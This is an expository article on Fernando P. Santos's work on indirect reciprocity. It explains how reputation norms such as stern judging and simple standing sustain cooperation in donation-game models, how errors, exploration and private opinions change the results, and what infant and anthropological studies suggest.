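# Fernando P. Santos on Reputation, Social Norms and Cooperation

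## How reputation can sustain cooperation among strangers

Fernando P. Santos is a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam who studies how cooperation can last among people, or machines, that may meet only once. According to his homepage, he received his doctorate from Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon in 2018. His thesis, *Dynamics of Reputation and the Self-organization of Cooperation*, is about how reputations form and affect behaviour. He wrote the core papers with Jorge M. Pacheco and Francisco C. Santos.

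Their common subject is indirect reciprocity, in which someone who helps another person is later helped by a third party who knows the helper's reputation. Alice helps Bob, Carol hears about it, and Carol later helps Alice. Under direct reciprocity, Bob himself would have to return the favour, which works only if he and Alice meet again. The biologist Richard Alexander coined the term "indirect reciprocity" and regarded moral systems as systems of this kind. Researchers have since studied when such helping can survive competition from people who accept help and give none. Nearly all of the evidence comes from mathematics and computer simulations of abstract agents that follow simple rules, so it applies to people only as far as they behave like those agents.

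### The donation game

The models reduce social life to one decision, whether to help. Two members of a population meet at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can help, which gives the recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to the donor, or refuse, which leaves both unchanged. *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* (Santos, Santos and Pacheco, 2016) sets b at 5 and c at 1 in its main results. Refusing saves the donor 1 point whatever anyone else does, so it is the selfish choice in a single meeting. But a person who has been donor once and recipient once gains 4 points if everyone helps and nothing if everyone refuses.

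Reputation can affect a donor's decision to help because each member of the population carries a label, good or bad, which the donor can check first. This allows four strategies. Some agents always help and some never help, whatever the recipient's label. Discriminators help good recipients and refuse bad ones, while paradoxical discriminators do the reverse. This last strategy isn't necessarily perverse, because "good" and "bad" are only names here and get their meaning from how people treat those who carry them.

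In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and colleagues (2025) calculated the value of a good label in an infinitely large population of discriminators, where observers ignore the donor's own past reputation. A good label is worth exactly one extra benefit b, the amount a recipient gains from being helped. A label lasts until its owner next acts as a donor, when observers judge afresh. Each meeting makes a person donor or recipient with equal chance, so people are recipients once, on average, between two turns as donor. In that turn, discriminators give b to a good person and nothing to a bad one. Suppose that helping a good recipient earns a good label, refusing earns a bad one, and observers get 1% of labels wrong. Helping then raises the donor's chance of a good label from 0.01 to 0.99. If b is 5, that increase is worth 4.9 points,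 while the donor gives up 1 point to help.

### Four norms and their verdicts

The argument so far assumes that observers reward donors for helping recipients with good reputations. A social norm is the rule an observer uses to assign the donor a new reputation after an interaction. This section covers second-order norms, under which the observer considers only the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Since there are two possible actions and two possible reputations, a norm must specify the donor's new reputation in four situations. Santos and colleagues write each norm as a string of four digits, with 1 where the donor becomes good and 0 where the donor becomes bad. Four norms matter most in this literature.

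| Norm | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |

All four norms judge donors the same way when the recipient is good, but they differ when the recipient is bad. Under stern judging, the donor earns a good reputation only by refusing to help. Under simple standing, the donor is judged good whether or not they help, and under shunning, the donor is judged bad in both cases. Under image scoring, the donor earns a good reputation only by helping, because the norm ignores the recipient's reputation.

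Four entries with two possible values each give 16 norms, but some of these are the same norm under different names. Swapping "good" and "bad" throughout, for donors and recipients alike, doesn't change how the population behaves. Simple standing, for instance, makes a donor bad only for refusing a good recipient, and its mirror image makes a donor good only for refusing a bad one. Twelve of the norms form six such pairs. The other four, including stern judging, are their own mirror images, leaving ten distinct norms. The same swap turns a discriminator into a paradoxical discriminator.

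In all of these models, the whole population shares a single norm, which the modeller fixes in advance. But experiments find that people's norms vary, according to *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025).

### Where the norms came from

Nowak and Sigmund (1998) introduced image scoring in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*. A player's score rose by one each time they helped and fell by one each time they refused. Each player's strategy was a threshold k, and they helped anyone whose score was at least k. In one simulation of 100 players, with b at 1, c at 0.1 and an average of 2.5 interactions per player in each generation, after 166 generations every player had a threshold of zero, the most discriminating of the cooperative strategies.

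When Nowak and Sigmund let one offspring in a thousand take up a random strategy, the population no longer settled into a stable state. While defectors were rare, players who helped everybody did as well as discriminators and spread by chance. Defectors then spread by exploiting them, discriminators displaced the defectors, and the cycle began again. Nowak and Sigmund also showed that, in a simplified version of the model, cooperation requires q > c/b, where q is the probability that a player knows the other's score. In simulations where about ten random onlookers saw each interaction, cooperative strategies averaged 90% of a population of 20 over time, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100.

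Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses to help a low scorer loses score, a weakness Nowak and Sigmund noted themselves. The result of Glynatsi and colleagues shows how serious this is in the two-label version. Helping a bad recipient costs c and earns a good label worth b, so a self-interested donor does better by helping than by refusing, as long as observers are fairly accurate. Donors therefore have no incentive to discriminate, and without discriminators a good label is worth nothing.

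The economist Robert Sugden had described a remedy in 1986 called standing, in which a refusal harms the donor's reputation only if it was unjustified, and refusing a bad person is justified. Laboratory experiments give both ideas some support. *The complexity of human cooperation under indirect reciprocity*, a review by Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2021), cites an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski in which participants tended to help those who had been generous to others. It also cites one by Bolton and colleagues in which cooperation rose further when participants had information about the reputation of their partners' earlier partners. An observer needs this information to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

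Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004), in *How should we define goodness?*, systematically examined all 4,096 combinations of 16 strategies and 256 norms. There were 256 norms rather than 16 because they could also take account of the donor's own reputation. Eight combinations could keep cooperation stable, and these became known as the "leading eight". In all eight, helping a good person is good, refusing a good person is bad, and a good donor who refuses a bad person stays good. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, described the successful approach as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving, and it works even when donors sometimes fail to help and observers sometimes misreport. Only two of the eight, stern judging and simple standing, use second-order norms. Shunning and image scoring are excluded because they give a good donor a bad reputation for refusing to help a bad person.

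Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named stern judging two years after that search, in *Stern-Judging*. They simulated competition between norms in 64 tribes of 64 members, each tribe with one of the 256 norms. Inside a tribe, strategies that earned more spread. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict, and the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's. Over 500 runs for each value of b, stern judging emerged as the winner under every form of conflict they tested. They chose the name for the norm's mixture of "implacable punishment" and "prompt forgiving". Every meeting offers the donor one good move and one bad move, and a single good move restores a lost reputation.

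The simulation's conditions favored stern judging. Donors and observers each made errors only once in a thousand times, and everyone in a tribe held the same opinion of everyone else. The authors also admit that their way of passing on norms, entry by entry, is artificial. The simulation is good evidence that a norm can win without using the donor's own reputation, but weaker evidence that stern judging would win in a noisier world.

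### Errors, imitation and the cooperation index

Santos and colleagues added more noise to the model in 2016 through three kinds of error. An execution error occurs when a donor intends to help but fails to, with probability ε, perhaps for lack of time or money. Nobody who means to refuse helps by accident. An assignment error occurs when the observer assigns the opposite of the reputation that the norm prescribes, with probability α. A private assessment error occurs when an individual misreads someone's public reputation, with probability χ, and it can affect both donors' decisions and observers' judgments. They usually set ε to 0.08 and both α and χ to 0.01. A discriminator who meets a good recipient therefore helps with probability 0.99 × 0.92, or about 0.91.

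Reputations are otherwise public in this model, meaning everyone has the same opinion of each person. A bystander assigns the reputation, which then spreads through the population without distortion.

Strategies change by imitation. An agent compares the average payoff of its own strategy with that of another agent's strategy and switches to the other with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βΔf))

where Δf is the other strategy's payoff minus its own. The payoff itself is b times the chance of receiving a donation, minus c times the chance of making one. The number β says how strongly payoffs guide imitation. With β close to zero, switching is a coin toss; with β very large, agents always copy the better strategy and never the worse. At β = 1, the value in the main results, an advantage of 1 point gives a 73% chance of switching, and a disadvantage of 1 point still gives 27%. Worse strategies can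 thus spread by luck, and in a population of a few dozen luck counts for a good deal.

Agents sometimes adopt a random strategy instead of imitating a more successful one. The probability that they do so is the exploration rate μ, which *Evolution of cooperation under indirect reciprocity and arbitrary exploration rates* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2016) studies separately. The analytical part of the work on small societies assumes that μ is very small. A new strategy then either dies out or takes over the whole population before another appears, so at most two strategies are ever present together. The population spends nearly all its time in one of four states, in which everybody always helps, never helps, discriminates, or discriminates paradoxically.

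Santos and colleagues compare norms by their cooperation index, η, which is the long-run share of interactions that end in a donation. They calculate it by multiplying the fraction of time the population spends in each of these uniform states by the share of donations in that state, then adding up the results. When ε is 0.08, a population that always helps donates in 92% of its interactions, and one that never helps donates in none. For a population of discriminators, the share depends on how many of them have a good reputation at any moment, which varies enormously with the norm.

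### How many discriminators are good

The following calculation is this reference's own. It assumes a very large population consisting only of discriminators, with ε = 0.08, α = 0.01 and, to keep the algebra short, χ = 0. Let g be the share of people with a good reputation once that share has stopped changing.

Under stern judging a discriminator can earn a bad verdict in only one way, by meeting a good recipient and failing to deliver the help. This happens with probability εg, so the verdict is good with probability 1 − εg. Observers then turn 1% of verdicts into their opposite, which gives

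g = α + (1 − 2α)(1 − εg)

and hence g = 0.99 / 1.0784, or about 0.92. A donation takes place when the recipient is good and the donor does not fail, which comes to about 84% of interactions.

Under shunning a discriminator earns a good verdict only by meeting a good recipient and delivering the help, with probability (1 − ε)g. The equation becomes

g = α + (1 − 2α)(1 − ε)g

and g = 0.01 / 0.0984, or about 0.10. Only some 9% of interactions end in a donation, although everybody is following the same strategy as before and making mistakes at the same rate. Even if such a population never abandoned discrimination, its cooperation index would be stuck at about 0.09.

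The reason is that under shunning a bad reputation passes from recipient to donor. Suppose one person fails to deliver a donation and becomes bad. The next discriminator to meet that person refuses to help and becomes bad too, as would a donor who helped, because shunning assigns a bad reputation to any donor who meets a bad recipient. Donors who later meet either of these two become bad in the same way. Unless an observer makes a mistake, a bad person can become good again only by helping someone good, and good people become harder to find. If everyone starts out good and acts as donor once per round, about 91% of people are good after the first round under both shunning and stern judging. The share stays close to that level under stern judging, but under shunning it drops to 42% after ten rounds and is still falling.

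Simple standing gives the same result as stern judging here, and image scoring gives the same result as shunning. The norms in each pair differ only in how they judge a donor who helps a bad recipient, which discriminators who read every label correctly never do. Agents who always help, including when the recipient is bad, keep a good reputation under simple standing but tend to lose it under stern judging. This difference affects how the two norms rank when strategies compete in a small population.

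## Which norms work in small populations, and what errors and exploration change

A strategy that earns slightly less than its rivals always dies out in an infinite population, but in a population of 50 it can spread by luck and even take over. Most earlier models of indirect reciprocity, including Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search for the leading eight, assumed infinite populations, and Santos and colleagues doubted that the results would apply to a group as small as a hunter-gatherer camp. They cited a study of direct reciprocity in which finite populations favoured reciprocators while infinite ones favoured defectors. Earlier researchers had also tested whether a rare mutant could displace the discriminators. Santos and colleagues thought this test was insufficient, because discriminators can be very hard to displace and still help hardly anybody, as happens under shunning, so they compared norms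 by their cooperation index.

### Reputations settle, then strategies compete

The calculation has two levels. Each is a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next step depends only on the present state. At the lower level, strategies stay fixed while reputations change. Suppose that in a population of 50, 25 people discriminate and 25 always help. The state records how many discriminators and how many helpers have good reputations, each from 0 to 25, so there are 26 × 26 = 676 possible states. Each interaction can change one person's reputation from good to bad or back. In the long run each state occurs with a fixed frequency, and these frequencies give the average payoff of each strategy. Santos and colleagues repeat the calculation for every way of dividing the population between two strategies.

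At the upper level, a single mutant appears in a population where everyone else shares another strategy. Its descendants by imitation eventually take over or disappear. The chance that they take over is

ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−β[Δf(1) + … + Δf(i)]))

where the sum runs over i from 1 to Z − 1, Z is the population size, and Δf(j) is the mutant strategy's payoff advantage when j people use it. If the two strategies always earn the same, ρ is 1/Z, or 2% in a population of 50. If the mutant strategy earns less, the disadvantages add up inside the exponential, so its chance shrinks quickly as the population grows. The values of ρ for all pairs of strategies define a second chain with only four states, one per strategy. Its long-run frequencies are the shares of time that enter the cooperation index.

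This method assumes that reputations settle before anyone changes strategy and that exploration is very rare (the small-mutation approximation). Santos and colleagues dropped these assumptions in simulations and found that the results held across a wide range of mutation rates and speeds of reputation change. The first assumption is still conventional ten years later, for example in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026).

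### The ranking from 5 people to 130

The main results cover populations of 5 to 130 people, a range that includes typical hunter-gatherer communities. Stern judging produces the highest cooperation index at every size. Simple standing also sustains a good deal of cooperation, but less than stern judging, and the gap closes only as the population becomes large. Shunning assigns too many bad labels, which reduces cooperation. Image scoring generally does worst of the four, except in very small populations. Most of the other norms produce almost no cooperation.

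Under stern judging, simple standing and shunning, no mutant strategy does better than chance against discriminators, so their resistance to mutants can't explain why the three norms differ. Part of the explanation is that under stern judging, a population of 50 spends about half its time with everyone discriminating and the other half with everyone discriminating paradoxically, and it cooperates in both states.

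In the paradoxical state, nearly everyone is labelled bad. A donor who meets a bad recipient helps, and stern judging labels the donor bad for doing so. The donor therefore stays bad and will receive help in turn, so the label "bad" marks the people who deserve help. None of the other norms sustains cooperation under both labellings. Santos and colleagues point out that separate populations under stern judging could each cooperate fully while attaching opposite meanings to the two labels.

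### One unconditional helper among discriminators

The other advantage of stern judging shows up when one person in a population of discriminators starts helping everybody. The payoffs below, which are not from Santos and colleagues, extend the earlier calculation, with a very large population and χ = 0. They count one turn as donor and one as recipient.

Discriminators earn about 3.38 under both stern judging and simple standing. Under stern judging, the lone helper loses reputation each time it helps a bad recipient. It has a good reputation about 84% of the time, compared with 92% for the discriminators, so it receives less help while giving more, and earns about 2.96, or 0.42 less than they do. Under simple standing, the helper is good exactly as often as a discriminator, and earns 0.08 less only because it also helps the few bad recipients. Setting χ to 0.01, as Santos and colleagues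 do, changes the gap to 0.45 under stern judging and 0.05 under simple standing.

Under simple standing, the payoff gap of 0.08 is small enough that a discriminator who compares payoffs with the helper still copies it 48% of the time. In a population of 10, a lone helper's strategy takes over a little more than half as often as it would if payoffs were equal. That ratio falls to about a tenth in a population of 50, because the strategy needs many more lucky steps to take over. Under stern judging, the ratio is less than a tenth even in a population of 10, and practically zero in a population of 50.

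Once everyone helps unconditionally, a defector receives as much help as anyone but gives none, so its payoff is 0.92 higher. Its strategy then takes over about 60% of the time. Cooperation is then hard to restore. Under simple standing, about half of a population of defectors have a good label, since refusing to help a bad person counts as good. A lone discriminator helps that half and gets nothing in return, and discrimination becomes advantageous only when about a fifth of the population practises it. So unconditional helpers drift in, defectors replace them, and the population may stay uncooperative for a long time. Santos and colleagues found that in larger populations discriminators more often replace the helpers before defectors do, which is how simple standing catches up.

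The same calculation gives opposite results for the two weaker norms. Under image scoring, a lone helper earns 2.9 more than the discriminators around it, so discrimination collapses and leaves the population open to defectors. A lone helper earns 0.83 less than the discriminators under shunning, so discriminators are secure no matter how rarely they help.

### What each kind of error does

Santos and colleagues varied the three error rates one at a time in a population of 60. Stern judging remained the best norm throughout.

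Execution errors raise cooperation under simple standing, even though each one is a failed donation. Without errors, a population of discriminators and unconditional helpers would contain no bad people, so the two strategies would behave identically and nothing would stop helpers from drifting in. A failed donation to a good recipient makes the donor bad, and discriminators then earn more than helpers by refusing to donate to that person. In the simplified calculation, a lone helper's disadvantage grows from 0.02 to 0.14 as the error rate ε rises from 0.01 to 0.2. Under shunning, execution errors do harm because each new bad label spreads to other donors. Raising ε from zero to 0.08 cuts the share of good discriminators from 50% to 10%.

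Assignment errors raise cooperation under both norms. Under simple standing, they give some people bad reputations, so discriminators have someone to refuse, as they do with execution errors. Under shunning, they give some people good reputations, which are otherwise hard to recover. Raising the assignment error rate α from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the share of discriminators with good reputations from 10% to 38%.

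Private assessment errors lower cooperation under every norm because they mislead both donors and observers. These errors are momentary misreadings of a shared record, and they do far less damage than lasting disagreements. All three kinds of error generally matter more as the population grows. In large populations with few execution or assignment errors, stern judging is the only norm that promotes cooperation.

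### Frequent exploration

People may try new behaviour far more often than the small-mutation approximation allows. Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, notes that estimated mutation rates are well outside the approximation's valid range. To allow for more frequent exploration, Santos and colleagues' second 2016 paper varied the exploration rate μ from 0.00002 (0.001/Z, where Z is the population size of 50) to 1. Fifty people can be split among four strategies in 23,426 ways, so they used simulations, with 100 runs of ten million generations at each setting. They also set all three error rates to 0.01, whereas ε had been 0.08 in the first paper.

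The approximation held over a wide range, but exploration clearly affected cooperation once μ passed about 0.002. High exploration rates increased cooperation under simple standing and image scoring and slightly reduced it under stern judging and shunning. Stern judging still produced the most cooperation overall, followed by simple standing. Near μ = 1, cooperation approached one half under every norm because strategies had become random. A quarter of people then always help, a quarter never do, and the rest are discriminators and paradoxical discriminators, who help opposite groups. These effects kept the same direction when Santos and colleagues raised any one of the error rates to 0.1.

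Under simple standing, exploration introduces discriminators into a population of defectors until there are enough of them to make a good reputation beneficial. This matters particularly at the lower error rates. When all three rates are 0.01, a lone unconditional helper among discriminators gets a slightly higher payoff than they do, so the population tends to move towards unconditional helping and then defection. Under image scoring, exploration keeps the population away from universal defection, and the strategies rise and fall in cycles instead. Under stern judging, exploration pulls the population away from its two cooperative states, which are more cooperative than any mixture of strategies.

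Santos and colleagues conclude from this that, in general, exploration does harm by disturbing cooperation when a norm keeps it stable, but helps a population escape defection when a norm allows it to settle there.

Shunning fits the rule badly, although they list it as an example of the first kind. Even with all errors at 0.01, only about 21% of interactions among discriminators end in a donation under shunning, by the same simplified method with χ included. This state is stable but has little cooperation. They also describe a different mechanism for shunning, in which exploration adds defectors and paradoxical discriminators, who mostly get bad reputations and give other people bad reputations in turn, until discriminators and defectors are almost indistinguishable.

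Research on direct reciprocity supports the second half of the rule better than the first, because disturbances can apparently strengthen cooperation that already exists. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), more mutation shortens stays in defection in populations of 100, 500 and 1,000, until mutation becomes very frequent. It also shortens stays in cooperation in populations of 100, as the rule would predict, but in the two larger populations those stays remain the same or grow longer over most of the range of mutation rates. Nowak also reports that mutation undermines defectors, and adds that diverse communities of cooperators are more resilient than uniform ones.

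The best exploration rate may also be intermediate. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) let agents reciprocate in several ways, including helping a stranger because someone else had helped them. Cooperation was highest at a μ of about 0.1 and fell to around 50% when exploration was much rarer or more common. These models involve repeated encounters and richer strategies, so they don't refute the results for the four norms, but they make the rule look more like a summary of those norms than a general law.

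### Reputation in small societies

Anthropologists have good evidence for one of the model's premises, that a reputation for helping brings help. *How small-scale societies achieve large-scale cooperation* (Glowacki and Lew-Levy, 2022) reviews studies of foragers, herders and small farming communities. In highland Peru, known cooperators have more people to turn to for support. Among the Martu of Australia, hunters who share more meat have more cooperative partners. People who disregard norms face gossip, criticism and avoidance.

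None of this identifies which norm people use, because the four norms differ only over how a donor should treat a bad person. A test would have to record what neighbours thought of someone who refused to share with a known shirker, or who shared anyway. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* calls for more observation of how reputations and gossip work in different settings. It also describes reputations for several distinct qualities, such as generosity, knowledge and dominance, with different emphases for men and women in some societies, which a single good-or-bad label leaves out. People in a small community also meet again, so they may simply be returning favours (direct reciprocity).

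The relevant population size is uncertain too. Glowacki and Lew-Levy say local residential groups often have 10 to 30 people, well inside the model's range. But many groups change members several times a year. A Hadza man in Tanzania can expect to hunt with more than 300 other men during his life and talk with more than 400. If people learn from and judge everyone in that wider circle, the effective population may be large enough for simple standing to do nearly as well as stern judging.

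### What infants prefer

Santos and colleagues also cite experiments with very young children, which do bear on how to judge someone who helps a bad person. Hamlin, Wynn and colleagues (2011), in *How infants and toddlers react to antisocial others*, tested whether infants' preferences depend on whom a character helps or harms. In the procedure described in National Geographic's *Infants prefer a nasty moose if it punishes an unhelpful elephant*, a duck puppet tried to open a box, and one elephant helped it while another slammed the lid shut. One of the elephants then dropped a ball. One moose returned the ball and another stole it, and the infant chose between the two moose.

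The norms predict different choices. An infant using image scoring should always choose the giver, the moose that returned the ball. One using stern judging should choose the giver when the elephant had been helpful and the thief when it had been unhelpful. Simple standing and shunning give both moose the same label when the elephant is bad, so neither predicts a preference in that case. More than three quarters of five-month-olds chose the giver with either elephant, as image scoring predicts. Eight-month-olds mostly chose the giver when the elephant had been helpful and the thief when it had been unhelpful, as stern judging predicts. They preferred the giver when the victim was the duck, which had only suffered harm, so they weren't merely matching one unpleasant scene with another.

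That closely matches the model, though the model's donor only withholds help, while the thief takes something away. Choosing a puppet also isn't the same as assigning a reputation that others will later use. Elsewhere in the study, toddlers gave treats to helpful puppets and took them from unhelpful ones. Van de Vondervoort, Aknin and colleagues (2018) similarly found, in *Selectivity in Toddlers’ Behavioral and Emotional Reactions to Prosocial and Antisocial Others*, that 20-month-olds were more likely to give preferred toys to helpful puppets. Both results concern whom children help, so they support the discriminator strategy but don't show how children judge a third party who helps someone bad.

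Two later studies test the norm more directly. In *Context-dependent social evaluation in 4.5-month-old human infants*, Hamlin (2014) showed 55 infants the box scenes repeatedly until their attention fell. Even at that age they chose the giver or the thief according to the target's earlier behaviour, which suggests that the five-month-olds in 2011 had trouble following or remembering the show. This was Hamlin's own follow-up, not an independent replication. Meristo and Surian (2014), working in a separate laboratory, found in *Infants Distinguish Antisocial Actions Directed towards Fair and Unfair Agents* that ten-month-olds looked longer when a character hit or robbed someone who had shared unfairly than when the victim had shared fairly. The infants noticed who was harmed, but looking longer doesn't show that they approved.

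Most replication attempts have tested the simpler question of whether infants prefer a helper to a hinderer when they know nothing about the person being helped. All four norms are compatible with that preference, so confirming it wouldn't favour stern judging. In the original box study, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper, but Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed to reproduce the result in two attempts. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated an earlier experiment in which a character tries to climb a hill. They had detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. Rimol, Pfuhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do 9-month-old infants prefer prosocial others?*, used the box scenario again. According to the replication record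 for *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others*, 58% of 24 Norwegian infants and 57% of 30 Javanese infants chose the helper, neither significantly different from chance.

The ManyBabies collaboration repeated the hill experiment across many laboratories in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) and also failed to find the preference. But the 11-month-olds in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* looked longer at helpers. That experiment used a ball scene, which may produce a larger effect than the hill or the box, and measured looking, which may be less noisy than a single reach.

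None of these replications repeats the 2011 comparison between helpful and unhelpful targets, so they weaken its result without directly refuting it. To favour the thief because of how its target behaved, an infant must first tell the helpful elephant from the unhelpful one, and experiments that test this ability by which elephant infants reach for often find no preference.

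## What observers must remember, report and agree on

In the models described so far, a bystander sees every interaction, everyone learns the bystander's verdict, and nobody disputes it, but real observers forget things, keep quiet and disagree.

### Memory and complexity

Under a third-order norm, observers consider the donor's current reputation as well as the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) added a fourth item, the recipient's previous reputation, in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*. Observers can then treat a recipient who has just turned bad differently from one who was already bad.

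The donor's action and the three reputations can combine in 16 ways, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible norms. A donor can use the three reputations to decide whether to help, and these combine in eight ways, so there are 2^8 = 256 strategies. Santos and colleagues simulated every norm in a population of 50 in which all 256 strategies could appear, with b = 5, c = 1 and all three error rates at 0.01.

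They measured a norm's complexity by writing it as a logical formula and counting the literals. A literal is one mention of a fact or of its opposite, such as "the donor helped" or "the recipient is bad". The formula must be a list of alternatives joined by "or", with the literals inside each alternative joined by "and", and only the shortest such formula counts. Under stern judging, a donor is good if

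(the donor helped AND the recipient is good) OR (the donor refused AND the recipient is bad)

This formula has four literals, so the norm's complexity is 4. Simple standing has two, "the donor helped OR the recipient is bad", and image scoring has one. Complexity ranges from 0, for a norm that makes everybody good, to 32. Earlier research used the same count to describe how easily people learn a concept.

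About 0.2% of the 65,536 norms (some 130) produced cooperation above 90%, as did about 2% of the 256 third-order norms (five norms). Stern judging also exceeded 90%. More complex norms did no better, and every third- or fourth-order norm that did about as well was more complex than stern judging. When Santos and colleagues penalized agents for using complex strategies, the fourth-order norms stopped supporting cooperation.

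Stern judging is the simplest norm that works, but by this measure it is also the most complex second-order norm, tied with its exact opposite. Its complexity of 4 depends on the permitted form of the formula. An observer who checks whether the donor's action matched the recipient's label makes only one comparison.

Simple standing, the second-best norm when only four strategies compete, no longer sustains cooperation when there are 256. This is probably because more strategies can displace discriminators by chance, as unconditional helpers do in the smaller model. Of the 256 strategies, 15 help every good recipient and at least some bad ones, compared with only one of the original four.

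The successful norms share a pattern when the recipient's current and previous labels are the same. If both labels are good, a donor who helps becomes good and one who refuses becomes bad. If both are bad, a good donor who refuses stays good and a good donor who helps becomes bad. Only four of the leading eight norms, including stern judging, fit this pattern. Under the other four, including simple standing, a good donor who helps a bad person stays good.

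Santos and colleagues see a parallel in theoretical work on online trading, where publishing a seller's detailed history supports no more cooperation than publishing only the latest rating. They add that their model would need changes before it could apply to trading platforms.

### Who pays for the report

Someone also has to tell others what the donor did. In *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2018) gave this job to the recipient, who gives up some payoff to report, much as a buyer spends time reviewing a seller. The report is useful to everyone who meets the donor later. Reporting therefore has its own free-rider problem, in addition to the one about helping, because a selfish recipient stays silent and relies on other people's reports. If every recipient does this, labels no longer reflect what people have done, and donors have no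 reason to help for the sake of a good one.

Donors in the model try to anticipate whether a recipient will report, for example by looking at the reviews that person has written before. They therefore distinguish four kinds of recipient: good people who report, good people who stay silent, bad people who report and bad people who stay silent. A strategy specifies whether to help each kind and whether to report as a recipient. These five yes-or-no choices make 32 strategies. If the recipient stays silent, the others guess, with even odds, whether the donor helped or refused.

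Recipients have a reason to report if donors can anticipate whether they will. Helping a silent recipient can't improve the donor's reputation, so donors do better by refusing. A recipient who wants help must therefore seem likely to report. Reporting lowers the recipient's payoff by 0.1, which is worthwhile if it brings a donation worth 5. If donors couldn't recognise reporters, silent recipients would get just as much help and avoid that loss.

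Stern judging again produced the most cooperation in a population of 50, followed by simple standing. Cooperation under image scoring and shunning never exceeded 20%. Under stern judging, the population split most of its time equally between two states. Everyone reported in both, but in one they helped only reporters labelled good and in the other only those labelled bad. The same reversal of labels appears when reports are free.

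Cooperation under stern judging survived when reporting reduced a recipient's payoff by 20% as much as helping reduced a donor's, and donors misjudged whether a recipient would report about 10% of the time. It fell as either number rose. Misjudgements do harm because a donor may refuse a good recipient who seems likely to stay silent but then reports, which gives the donor a bad reputation. Donors who help every good recipient avoid this risk. Their advantage is about 0.04 points when donors misjudge 1% of recipients and about 0.3 when they misjudge 10%, according to a rough calculation that is not from Santos and colleagues. The calculation assumes a large population under stern judging, with the other errors at 1%. Once these donors take over, recipients lose nothing by staying silent, so reporting can die out.

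Santos and colleagues point to experiments in which people cooperated less when they believed others wouldn't learn of their actions. They recommend that online platforms display each user's past reviews and make reviewing easy. But recipients in their model never lie on purpose. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* included cheating in its simulations, and cooperation disappeared in almost all runs, including every run under stern judging. Shunning and simple standing were more resistant.

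### How one disagreement spreads

The main objection to all these results is that they assume reputations are public and misreadings are only momentary. In real groups, people see different events or interpret the same event differently, and they keep their own opinions afterwards.

Suppose everyone in a village uses stern judging and thinks well of everyone else. Ben helps a neighbour, but Ann misunderstands what she sees and decides that Ben is bad. Carl then helps Ben. The other villagers approve, but Ann thinks Carl has helped a bad person, so she considers him bad too. When Dora helps Carl, Ann turns against Dora for the same reason. Later Ann refuses to help Carl, as a discriminator should. The others see her refuse a good person and label her bad. One misunderstanding has changed opinions about four people, even though they all followed the norm.

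Under stern judging, an observer's verdict on the donor always depends on the recipient's label, whether the donor helps or refuses. Two observers who disagree about the recipient will therefore disagree about the donor, unless one of them makes a mistake. Let d be the share of people on whom two observers disagree, and p the chance that exactly one of them makes a mistake when judging a donor. After everyone has acted as donor once, the share becomes

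d(1 − p) + (1 − d)p

which stops changing only when d is one half. If each observer makes a mistake 1% of the time, p is about 0.02. Two observers who start in full agreement then disagree about 17% of people after ten rounds and 43% after fifty.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022), in *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, derived the same end state for a large population of discriminators in which everyone watches every interaction. Under stern judging, about half the population ends up considering each person good, whatever the error rate, though fewer errors delay this outcome. Reputations then carry no information, because as many people consider someone who always refuses good as consider someone who always helps good.

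Simple standing limits the spread because observers approve of help even when they think badly of the recipient. In the village, Ann would still have approved of Carl and Dora. By Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas, with an error rate of 1%, most people are seen as good by 99% of the population, and a few are seen as good by only about 2%.

### How much agreement cooperation needs

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) tested the leading eight when each individual forms its own opinions from unreliable information. Most of the eight failed to evolve, and the rest couldn't sustain full cooperation. Cooperation could drop considerably when errors were common.

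According to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, only consistent standing did very well when people were labeled simply good or bad. Under this third-order norm, good donors must refuse to help bad people, but bad donors can redeem themselves by helping anyone. With finer-grained reputations, three of the leading eight each made up over 80% of the population in the long run and a fourth made up almost 70%, but stern judging and simple standing still failed.

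*The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* also assumes private opinions. In its model, the norms that keep cooperation stable all let a good donor help a bad person and stay good. Four of the leading eight norms do this, and they are the same four that don't fit the pattern Santos and colleagues found with public reputations. Judging such donors bad, which protects cooperation when everyone agrees, thus seems to damage it when people disagree. The evidence is mixed, though, because consistent standing also judges these donors bad and still did best in the two-label model.

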